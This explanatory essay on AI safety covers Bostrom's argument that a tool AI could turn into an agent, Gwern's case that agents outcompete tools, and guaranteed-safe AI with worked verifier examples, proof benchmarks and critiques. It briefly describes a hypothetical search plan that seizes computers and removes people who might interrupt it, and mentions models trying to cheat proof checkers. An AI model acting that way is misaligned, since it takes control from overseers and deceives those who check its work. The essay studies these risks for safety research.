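Bostrom gave a reason in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared oracles and tools with genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and sovereigns, which act on their own to pursue long-range aims. He defined a tool as a system whose designers did not intend it to pursue goals, and counted a pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle.

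*Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, summarises what Bostrom says about oracles, genies and sovereigns. All three can do much the same things, since people can ask an oracle how to build a genie or order a genie only to answer questions. They differ in how people would keep control, and Bostrom did not think it obvious which was safest. An oracle looks safer than a genie, but it gives its operator enormous power, so the outcome depends on that person. An oracle can be useful even if nobody trusts it, provided that its answers are easy to check, like the factors of 8,051.

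A genie or a sovereign could also describe what it was about to do and wait for approval. The reading group's notes give a reason to doubt that this would help much. The description would have to leave out almost everything, so the AI would need to know which details might bother people. If it had misunderstood what people value without realising it, it couldn't tell which details to mention.

Bostrom's argument against tools starts from the way programmers hand over more and more of a task to software.

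1. A programmer specifies what counts as a solution and leaves the software to find one.
2. If the problem is hard, the software first has to plan its search: where to look, what data to gather and how to use its computing power.
3. By the software's own standard, a good plan is one that makes it likely to find a solution in time. A plan that begins by getting hold of more computers, and by removing people who might interrupt, could do very well by that standard.
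4. The software carries out its plan for the search, as it would any other.

An agent can appear inside a tool AI even if nobody asked for one. Bostrom therefore thought it might be better to build an agent on purpose, so that programmers could at least see what its decisions were based on.

The weak point is step 4. Karnofsky's program works through a list, so it never plans its search. A cleverer program might choose which entry to look at next, but that choice can do no harm if the program can only look at entries. Bostrom's story works only if the software can run code of its own or use a network while it is still searching. One member of the reading group made a related point about constraint solvers, programs that search for a solution that meets a list of conditions. He could pause one at any moment and say exactly what it would do next, so he did not expect an agent to emerge from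 it, though he was less confident about neural networks.

Later work on machine learning has made that exception important. Training is a search through possible networks for one that does well at a task. As another commenter on the notes pointed out, it may find a network that pursues a goal, and not necessarily the one the developers intended. Bostrom's argument is therefore weak when applied to a planner whose code people wrote and can read, but much stronger when applied to one produced by training. It is also the only one of these objections that would make tool AI pointless as a safety measure, because it implies that a developer could follow the design for a tool and still get an agent.

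### Would anyone stop at a tool?

Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software makes suggestions and leaves the decision to people. He wrote that a computer moves data around its memory without asking permission, and a car corrects a skid without first displaying a message. Trading programs buy and sell shares in millionths of a second. He thought programmers involve people when human advice is worth the trouble of getting it, which it usually isn't. He added that AI researchers were already more interested in building self-driving cars than in improving Google Maps. A year earlier, Karnofsky had said that no reasonable person would want to connect the two.

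Tallinn had written in 2011 that if several groups had powerful tools, competition would put pressure on each to cut the time its tool spent waiting for a human. Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* developed these remarks into a full argument that agents would beat tools.

Part of the argument is economic. Suppose a decision takes an hour of computing and an hour of human review. If the computing becomes a hundred times faster, the decision still takes just over an hour with the review, but only 36 seconds without it. As machines get faster, the review takes up a larger share of the total time.

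Human review can also stop improving decisions. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by choosing among moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that people check a tool less as they trust it more, so the human approval that makes it a tool may come to mean little.

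Chess is a favourable case for this argument, because the goal is simple and nobody disagrees about who won. When people can't fully state what they want, their review is more useful, and a company might keep it even if doing so had large drawbacks. Gwern allows that laws and the fear of disaster could slow the move to agents. He also lists a dissenter, Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that tools for narrow tasks would win out economically. But the pressure Gwern describes is real, and it affects even people who have no interest in taking over the world. YouTube, for example, switched from recommending videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next to a method trained by reward, which took account of later effects. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and explained that "we can really lead the users toward a different state".

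The newer part of Gwern's argument was that agents would be more intelligent as well as more useful, because a system learns and reasons better if it can choose its own data and decide how to use its computing time. Suppose a dial has 1,024 settings and a machine fails at every setting above some unknown point. A system that picks its own tests can start in the middle, rule out half the remaining range each time, and find the point in 10 tests. One that gets the results in random order needs about 680 on average before it can be sure. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached the level of a professional by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern also offered a short proof that an agent with enough data should at least match a tool, because it can always choose not to act.

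A system can choose the dial settings that tell it the most about the dial without having preferences about anything else in the world. AlphaGo's games against itself took place inside a computer. Several of Gwern's other examples are even less like acting in the world, such as networks that learn to give more weight to some parts of an image than to others. He can reasonably call these actions, but they are not what worries people about agents, and Karnofsky had already allowed his tool some safe ways of looking things up. Gwern's argument is strongest where the only way to learn is to intervene, as in testing a drug or finding out what persuades voters. There a tool would have to wait for people to run each experiment, which would make it slower and less useful, but no less safe.

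Gwern's remarks on Google Maps are a stronger objection to Karnofsky's case. The program may only display routes, but Google constantly tests versions on its users and keeps the ones that bring in more traffic and advertising. Drivers follow the directions, their phones send back the results, and Google uses them to choose the next version. Gwern calls this arrangement a "secret agent". Step 6 of Karnofsky's program is unchanged, but the loop that Tallinn warned about runs through the company and its customers without anyone having to set out to build it.

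For some years Gwern thought Bostrom's worry about agents inside tools was mostly theoretical. He changed his mind after GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, so it should have been a clear example of a tool, but Gwern found it very good at playing the part of an agent. In 2021 he wrote that language models had blurred the line between tools and agents, and that agency now seemed to arise by default in any capable system and to be hard to keep out. Programmers can still leave out the instruction to act, as Karnofsky proposed, but they can no longer assume, as he did, that the prediction step does nothing but predict. Since 2023, companies have also increasingly chosen to include the instruction.

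## How does guaranteed-safe AI work, and which parts are older?

Guaranteed-safe AI allows a system to act as an agent, as long as somebody first proves that its actions are safe. David Dalrymple, Max Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and others developed the idea in three publications between 2022 and 2024. Most of its parts are considerably older. The newest part is the plan to prove things about a model of the wider world that people would write with help from AI.

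### Three statements of the idea

Davidad (Dalrymple's online name) proposed in December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, to split an AI system's work into separate jobs. Some components would learn a world model from scientific data and help people state what they want. Others would search for a plan that does well in the model, and others would carry it out. He took the general approach from the "open agency" model of Drexler, who compared a capable AI system to an organisation with distinct roles for planning, deciding, acting and auditing. Very capable AI models could fill all the roles, so separating them doesn't have to make the system less capable. For example, DeepMind's MuZero plans its moves using a separate model of the game, and davidad thought it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go.

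He meant the system as a stopgap. It had to be capable enough to end the period in which some other AI might cause a catastrophe, and constrained enough not to cause one itself. The plan rested on four hypotheses:

- People can fully understand a world model that is accurate enough for this purpose, in the way they understand existing science.
- They can find features of possible futures that, if kept close to zero, make human survival very likely.
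- A checking program can put firm bounds on what a trained AI will do according to the model.
- Developers can limit how far ahead the AI plans, perhaps to a few decades, so that it does not fix the future permanently.

If any of these were false, davidad expected people to discover it before they deployed anything. That is plausible for the checking program, which would fail to find a proof, but less plausible for the world model, because people can be wrong about something they believe they understand.

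In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed extending proof from software to machines. With proof-carrying code, the owner of a computer decides whether to demand a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's "provably compliant hardware" would be unable to run a program without one. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the group would have to defeat all of them. The hardware could also stop working after an expiry date, outside a permitted area, or when a regulator stopped sending it cryptographic tokens.

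They called this the only path to controllable AI because of Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. It implies that any statement that is true in every situation fitting a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. So if no proof exists that a machine is safe, there must be some way for it to go wrong, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is right in principle for a computer with finite memory. But the shortest proof could be about as long as a list of everything the machine can do, and just 300 bits of memory can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So people may fail to find a proof even when a machine is safe.

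Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple learned how similar their plans were at the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The definition that Dalrymple and colleagues published the next year is broad enough to cover all of those plans. The safety specification should reflect the risks that a society has decided to accept, ideally after public deliberation. The world model must include every future effect relevant to the specification, and should be conservative where possible. The verifier's guarantee must be quantitative. It can be a proof that nothing can go wrong, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or even an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computing.

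### The guarantee, worked out for a tank

Let π be the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. Let φ be the safety specification, M a set of world models and ε the highest acceptable probability of failure. The guarantee is then:

P_m(π violates φ) ≤ ε, for every model m in M.

The verifier has to establish this inequality, but it doesn't have to explain how π works.

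Suppose a controller adds u to the pressure p in a tank, and a disturbance then adds d, which is at most 0.5. The specification is that the pressure must never exceed 10, and the world model is that the new pressure equals p + u + d. The new pressure is therefore at most p + u + 0.5, so every action with p + u no greater than 9.5 is provably safe.

If the pressure is 8.7 and an AI proposes to add 0.6, the sum is 9.3 and the verifier allows the change. If the AI proposes to add 1.0, the sum is 9.7, the pressure could reach 10.2, and the verifier rejects the change. The AI's complexity and goals don't affect the verifier's decision.

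The controller also needs a safe action at the next step. If the pressure has reached 9.8, doing nothing is unsafe, and the controller has to release at least 0.3. After a safe action the pressure is never above 10, so a vent that can release 0.5 in one step always leaves a safe choice. The same argument applies at every later step, which proves that the tank stays within its limit for as long as it runs.

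The method was in use before it was called guaranteed-safe AI. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, used it to protect a 100-litre water tank from a controller that was still learning by trial and error. The tank's inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds, so opening it can add 6 litres before it can close. Their program used the specification and a rough model of the tank to compute a "shield", which stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, whatever the controller has learned.

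A probabilistic version allows for rare faults. Suppose the pressure tank's inlet valve occasionally sticks, and d can then reach 2. The tank is still safe if p + u is at most 8. If p + u is between 8 and 9.5, the pressure can exceed 10 only when the valve sticks, so the probability of failure is at most the probability of a stuck valve. Suppose the specification allows a failure probability of 0.1% per step. The valve sticks in 0.02% of steps according to its maker, but 0.15% according to an independent laboratory. Averaging the two figures gives 0.085%, which is low enough to allow the action. But if M contains a model for each figure, the bound has to hold in both, so the verifier rejects any action that takes p + u above 8.

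Mathematicians call such a set of probability distributions a credal set (strictly, it also contains every mixture of its members). davidad relied on credal sets because they combine ordinary chance with uncertainty that nobody can put a number on. One commenter on his post explained the hope that a harmful plan, even if it looked harmless in most of the models, would look harmful in at least one. The commenter also thought that much of the difficulty was hidden in the choice of set. The set has to be wide enough to catch harmful plans and narrow enough to allow useful ones. If M includes a model in which d can reach 20, no action on the tank is safe and the controller is useless.

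M can also leave out the truth. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if the world model is wrong with probability at most q at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in 100,000 and the controller acts once a minute, this lower bound is 98.6% for a day but only 0.5% for a year. The bound is pessimistic, since an error in the model need not cause an accident. But it supports their suggestion that people approve a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

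### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A standard set of tests |
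| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Test templates with random details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic that uses some learned concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
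| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The same number does not mean the same thing in each column. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a verifier at level 8 or above, which rules out the kinds of testing that AI companies mostly rely on. For a formal proof they consider level 9 enough, because people can trust a simple checking program without reading the proof. One system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it, but the weakest part limits the whole guarantee. The tank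 has a proof at level 10, since anyone can do the addition, but the proof guarantees little if the engineers guessed the figure of 0.5.

Specifications get harder to write as a system's work becomes more general. "The pressure never exceeds 10" is easy to specify, but a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one in which an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 1 and the default is 0.6. If a heating controller saves fuel and leaves a tenant cold, at 0.4, when another setting would have left him at 0.8, it has harmed him. If the default is 0.3, the same action does no harm, although the tenant is just as cold. Somebody has to choose the default, and Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting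 point.

### What the proof is about

One option is to prove something about the neural network itself. Suppose the tank's controller is a network with a single unit, which adds 0.9 × (9.5 − p) when p is below 9.5 and nothing otherwise. Engineers can check the two cases separately.

1. When p is below 9.5, p + u equals 0.1p + 8.55, which is always less than 9.5. The network is safe.
2. When p is 9.5 or more, u is 0. If p is 9.8, the pressure could reach 10.3. The network is unsafe.

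The attempted proof has exposed a fault in the network, which never opens the vent. Adding a second unit that releases p − 9.5 whenever p is above 9.5 would correct this. But each extra unit can double the number of cases to check, so 30 units can produce a billion. Verification tools can avoid checking most of them, but large networks have far more than 30 units, and nobody has a formula for most of what these networks should do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

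The alternative is to have the network produce an action, a plan or a program that comes with a proof, without verifying the network itself. For the tank, the entire proof is "8.7 + 0.6 = 9.3, which is below 9.5", and it would be just as short if the network had a trillion units. The check does not ensure that the network proposes anything useful, so the tank needs a default action, such as opening the vent, for when every proposal fails.

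In 2022 davidad favoured proving properties of the neural network. He argued that a person interpreting a network understands only some of it, whereas a checking program deals with all of it. AI could speed up the program's search for a proof but could not make it accept a false one.

Tegmark and Omohundro favoured the alternative, and expected that the most powerful programs in use would generally not be neural networks. In their view, networks are better than other software at learning, but have no special advantage once they have learned. An AI could write what it had learned as ordinary code, or other AI tools could extract the method from the network, and the resulting program could run just as fast. They worried that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might need to be at least as intelligent as a person, in which case the safe version would arrive after the dangerous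 one.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept either kind of proof in their 2024 definition. They also explain why they would rather people understood the world model than the policy. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a full explanation of how to play well would not. If the same is true elsewhere, a readable description of the world is a more realistic goal than a readable description of a very capable system's decisions.

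A more recent option is to prove properties of the software around the AI. *Containment Verification* (2026) assumes the AI could issue any command its interface can express, and proves that the surrounding program never lets a forbidden effect through. The program is written in Dafny, a language whose tools check code against its specification. The proof holds for any AI, however capable, much as the geofence on Boeing's helicopter worked whatever the camera did. But it depends on the modeled effects matching what the running software does. It also doesn't stop commands that are permitted but harmful, unless somebody writes a rule against them.

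### Older versions of each part

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the first system to combine a world model, a specification and a verifier was the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. They also name earlier work by four of their co-authors, Sanjit Seshia, Jeannette Wing, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy, as central examples of their approach.

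The closest earlier match to guaranteed-safe AI is in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), an early version of the 2022 article that Dalrymple and colleagues cite. It describes ordinary formal verification as starting from a description of the system, S, a description of its environment, E, and a property, Φ. The verifier checks whether S has the property Φ in E, and if not, it usually supplies an example of the failure. In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, E is a world model and Φ is a safety specification.

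Seshia and colleagues also explained why E is harder to write for AI. Engineers who verify ordinary software can use a loose description of the environment that includes behaviour that never happens. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they may be unable even to list the relevant variables, and a model in which other drivers might do anything produces many false alarms. Seshia and colleagues therefore wanted the car to keep checking its assumptions about the environment as it drives. They also recommended an existing kind of model that allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, much as davidad's credal sets do. The 2024 paper includes versions of both ideas.

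They advised writing specifications for the behaviour of the whole system. Nobody knows how to write a formal rule for recognising a pedestrian, but "keep a minimum distance from every object" is straightforward and doesn't mention the network that does the recognising. This works well when the harm is physical and measurable. It helps little with the chatbot, because advice is all that the system produces.

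Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, paid more attention to data. She wrote traditional verification as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M has the property P in the environment E. For a trained model she proposed D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data, including unseen data. For example, a hiring tool might have to be provably fair to future applicants as well as to those in its training records. Nobody expects it to be fair for every imaginable set of applicants, so somebody has to specify which sets the proof must cover. Wing recognised that this could be circular, since people may describe the unseen data using the same assumptions they used to build the model. The world model in the 2024 framework raises the same question. Wing's formula can establish how a model treats its inputs, but Dalrymple and colleagues also want to know what happens in the world as a result.

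Russell (2022) proposed in *If We Succeed* that machines should be uncertain about the true objective when nobody can write it down. He explained the idea in a 2025 talk, reported in Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*. In an "assistance game", a person and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. Suppose the machine assigns an 80% chance that an action is worth 1 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −2. If it acts at once, the average payoff is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If it asks first, and the person stops it when the action is bad, the average is 0.8. The machine therefore has a reason to ask and to let people switch it off, as long as asking lowers the payoff only slightly and the person judges well.

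Dalrymple and colleagues list this as one possible source of specifications, because a verifier could check that a machine benefits the person according to such a game. But Russell's guarantee depends on the machine's incentives, whereas a proof about the tank does not. In 2022 davidad acknowledged a lot of similarity between his plan and Russell's programme, but he wanted people to state their preferences in conversation, in terms of the world model, instead of having a machine infer them from behaviour. He also thought that a stopgap could do without most human values.

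The verifier's main ancestor is "autoformalization", the use of AI to translate mathematics from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Doing this by hand took more than 20 person-years for the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019 draft, published in 2020), Szegedy proposed training a translator and a theorem prover together, so that each would supply examples for the other. He thought the system could eventually turn a description of a task into a formal specification, code and a proof that the code is correct. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported a first result, in which language models translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly.

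Tegmark and Omohundro agree with Szegedy about the code and the proof, and they give a reason to expect progress in finding proofs. A proof with 40 steps and two choices at each step has about a trillion candidates, but if an AI can divide it into two proofs of 20 steps, there are only about two million. They disagree with him about the specification, which they want people to write, with AI only helping. Szegedy warned that a translator trained on poorly filtered formal statements could gradually start to mistranslate. That wastes effort in mathematics, but in a safety specification it could produce a valid proof of the wrong requirement.

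The hardware has an ancestor in Omohundro's scaffolding, whose first systems would provably run only on particular machines.

### A model of the wider world

The world model has no clear precursor on the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind. Engineers have long written models by hand for aircraft controllers, and scientists have done the same for epidemics. Seshia and colleagues built models of human drivers from data they gathered in driving simulators. Each of these models covers a narrow part of the world, and specialists decide what goes into it.

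Some examples in the 2024 paper would go far beyond this. For an AI that translates programs from one language into another, the world model need only describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, which is ordinary verification. For an AI that gives medical advice, the model would have to describe the human body and the environmental causes of disease. For one that designs climate interventions, the model would have to predict the climate's response well enough to prove that a plan is safe.

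Nobody could write such models unaided, so davidad proposed that AI systems draft them piece by piece. People would review each piece, as programmers review one another's code, and software would record who had approved what and where reviewers disagreed. Other AI systems would look for events that the model allows but people would find very surprising, since these may indicate a mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the pieces as probabilistic programs, which can include chance events. A line in one might specify that d is at most 0.5 unless the valve sticks, and that the valve sticks in 0.15% of steps. People can read and dispute a line like that, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network. Probabilistic programs and tools for proving things about some simple kinds of them existed long before 2022. The new proposal is to have AI write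 probabilistic programs about almost any subject and to base a safety guarantee on them.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) illustrates how this might work on a small scale with an imagined robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. When the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model writes a short probabilistic program to describe the situation. A checker tests the program against the specification and returns any counterexample, and the language model revises the program until it passes. Delgrange warns that a robot trained mostly in the main corridor may find a quicker route that its world model predicts is safe only because the robot has never been there when forklifts were using it. He wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified, which requires a reliable estimate of how accurate the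 world model is in places the robot has rarely visited.

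## Which old objections to proving AI safe have been answered?

Since 2024, AI systems have become good enough at writing proofs to answer one of the oldest objections to formal verification, that it takes too much labour. Proving things about large neural networks is still as hard as critics said it would be. People who work on guaranteed-safe AI now mostly check a network's outputs instead, which limits them to uses where they can define precisely what a safe output is. They have made the least progress on the objection Fetzer raised in 1988, that a proof about a model cannot show that the model matches the world.

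### How cheap proofs have become

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, which few companies could afford. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this work language models could take over. "Vericoding" is their name for writing a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. In one task, the model must write a program that adds two numbers written as strings of 0s and 1s, and prove that the result always has the right value.

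They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in much of the reasoning once the programmer has annotated the code. In Lean, which mathematicians also use, the programmer has to supply more of the steps. Each model had five attempts at most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after a failure. A separate script looked for cheating, such as a line that tells the checker to assume something false, from which anything can be proved.

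At least one of nine models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The best single models succeeded on 68%, 31% and 18%. Bursuc and colleagues also tested the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct. The best model's score on that task rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

The Lean figure soon went out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, retested 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of these in the original study. The newer GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% in nearly the same set-up, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Yao then let it reason, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's library of mathematics. It solved 60.3% with up to 10 calls to the model per task, at an estimated cost of about 15 cents a task,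 and 95.0% with up to 50 calls. On the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, its score rose from 9.7% to 87.1%. Repeated attempts helped weaker models much less, and GPT-5.4-mini solved only 57.0% of the tasks with up to 50 calls.

Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on whole software projects, including blockchain protocols and distributed systems. Its 43 projects, rebuilt in Lean, have 743 functions for the agents to write and 2,705 specifications for them to prove. In a banking example, one specification is that a new account has a balance of zero. A project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification, since any gap leaves room for a bug.

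The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects, and ten were not solved by any agent. Most failures involved properties that depend on several parts of a project. The agents tended to work on each specification separately, when they needed to build a library of shared intermediate results first. Some made their work easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The rules allowed this, but a company that did the same might get a correct program that was too slow, unless the specifications also covered speed.

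Agents do better when people have already divided the work into steps. Iris is a library for reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once in shared memory, and a single lemma (an intermediate theorem) in it can take an expert hours or days to prove. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave an ordinary coding tool running Claude Opus 4.7 one lemma at a time and let it choose its own approach. When the checker rejected a proof, their software returned the failed step and the model tried again, up to 30 times. The tool proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and another 217 about standard components of the programming language Rust. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of their targets, which were easier.

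People had published proofs of the Iris lemmas years before, so the model may have memorized some of them. *RAIN* (2026) provides better evidence, because its agent proved more than 90% of its targets in a collection that came out after the model's release. The agent also cost much less to run than general-purpose coding agents.

Computer-checked mathematics has advanced just as fast. In mid-2024 the best systems proved about half of the problems in miniF2F, a standard set of competition questions. By August 2025 Seed-Prover had proved 99.6% of them, and with a companion program for geometry it solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Early systems of this kind needed special training on proofs, but by May 2026, as Yao describes, general-purpose language models with access to Lean's tools could compete with them.

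Tegmark (2025) said in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that his team's checking process was just 300 lines of Python and that the team was using vericoding on the messaging app Signal. But in all these experiments the AI received the statement it had to prove. Experts had spent a decade deciding which lemmas Iris should contain, and Ye and colleagues reviewed every specification by hand. Proving now takes far less work, and most of the work that remains is deciding what to prove.

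### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can prove useful properties of small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues studied networks of 300 units each that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. One of the colleagues later co-authored the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI. The team proved, for instance, that certain networks never report the sky as clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so in practice the time a proof takes can grow exponentially with the number of units in the worst case.

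Another method needs less computation. It starts with a range for the input, such as 0 to 1, works out a range for each unit in the first layer, and uses those ranges to work out the next layer's, continuing through the network. The final range is certain to contain every true output, but it may be far too wide. Suppose two units both pass on the input unchanged, and another unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the two units as if they could vary separately, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. If each layer doubled the width of the range in this way, 20 layers would make it about a million times too wide, and the guarantee would be useless.

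Understanding how a network works can tighten the bound. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick out the largest of a few numbers, then proved lower bounds on how often the networks were right. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. A computer can do this for four numbers between 0 and 63, which give about 16.8 million inputs, but ten numbers give more than a billion billion, too many to check.

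A shorter proof has to use some fact about how the network works, for example that it attends most to the largest number and then copies it. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that more accurate understanding gave better guarantees. But real networks follow such a method only approximately. The leftover errors had no pattern, so a short proof had to assume the worst case for each one, and these worst cases added up.

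Later that year, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues followed up by studying networks with one hidden layer that had learned how rearrangements of five objects combine. They turned their explanation of the networks into a proof that ran three times faster than checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This guarantee does come from understanding the networks, but there are only 14,400 cases to check, and each has a single right answer that can be looked up. A frontier model has billions of times as many possible inputs, even if we count only short sentences.

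People on both sides of the argument now largely agree that proofs about the weights of large models are impractical. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who criticised the whole approach in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that these weights are completely intractable to reason about. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied to him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). In a footnote, Ammann largely agreed about the weights and added that guaranteed-safe AI does not seek guarantees about large models. Omohundro wrote in the comments that proofs were worthwhile for simpler networks but unlikely to be practical for transformers.

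Omohundro would instead use a "gatekeeper", which checks a proof about each proposal, as the tank's verifier did, so the size of the network doesn't matter. But a gatekeeper can guarantee safety only where somebody can state formally which proposals are safe, as engineers can for valve settings but may not be able to for emails to a colleague.

Tegmark still hopes to turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code. He conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of their knowledge. If he is right, more capable systems might be easier to control. So far, the evidence shows that AI can write verified programs from a given specification, which is a different skill from writing out everything it knows.

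### A valid proof and an unsafe tank

In the pressure tank example, the engineers assumed that a disturbance adds at most 0.5 at each step. Suppose it can add 0.8. The pressure is 8.7 and the AI proposes to add 0.6. The verifier allows the change because the sum, 9.3, is below its limit of 9.5. The disturbance then adds 0.8 and the pressure reaches 10.1, above the safe limit of 10. Every step of the proof is correct, so a better verifier would have accepted it too.

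Correcting the figure alone does not restore the guarantee. If the disturbance can reach 0.8, an action is safe only when it leaves the pressure at 9.2 or less before the disturbance arrives. From a pressure of 10, the controller would have to release 0.8 in one step, but the original vent was only guaranteed to release 0.5. The engineers need a bigger vent, and they could not have learned this from any proof that assumed the old figure.

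A model can also be wrong about what the controller knows. Suppose the gauge shows the pressure one step late. It reads 8.7, but since then the controller has added 0.6 and the disturbance another 0.5, so the true pressure is 9.8. The verifier uses the old reading and allows another 0.6. Once somebody has noticed the delay, the remedy is fairly simple: the verifier can assume the highest pressure consistent with the late reading. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) extended the kind of safety shield used for the 100-litre water tank to handle delayed observations, and tested it on simulated cars.

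Omissions from the specification are harder to notice, because nothing in the tank's behaviour contradicts the model. If the tank holds a poisonous gas, opening the vent may kill people outside. The verifier still approves this, because it keeps the pressure below 10, which is all the specification requires.

### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson made the fullest case against guaranteed-safe AI on these grounds in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He compared what advocates promised with what engineers actually prove, and gave five reasons to doubt that strong guarantees against major AI threats would arrive soon.

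- Proofs are about symbols. Engineers verified an onboard computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.
- The worst threats are too complicated to model. Dickson thought that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A body has about 36 trillion cells.
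- Even a perfect model needs data about how things stand at the start. Google's map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same detail would fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives.
- AI would help with proofs, but the hard part is modelling and specification. Dickson expected major help with those only from superintelligence, by which time it would be too late.
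- Nobody could easily confirm that the machine in front of them was the one in the proof. It might have a hidden back door or a faulty transistor, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all.

He concluded that people should not expect proof that a DNA synthesiser is safe, that a drone will never harm anyone, or that a chatbot will never misinform. If these comparatively simple guarantees were unachievable, he saw even less hope of proving that people would keep control of advanced AI.

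### Ammann's response

Ammann's main reply is that an inexact model can still support a sound guarantee, as long as it allows for everything that can really happen. It may also allow for more. Engineers who are unsure about the tank could assume that the disturbance adds at most 1. They would then prove a stricter rule, that an action must leave the pressure at 9 or less, and with a large enough vent the tank would stay safe even though the true figure is 0.8. However, they couldn't use the top of the tank's range. If they had assumed 5, they would lose half the range.

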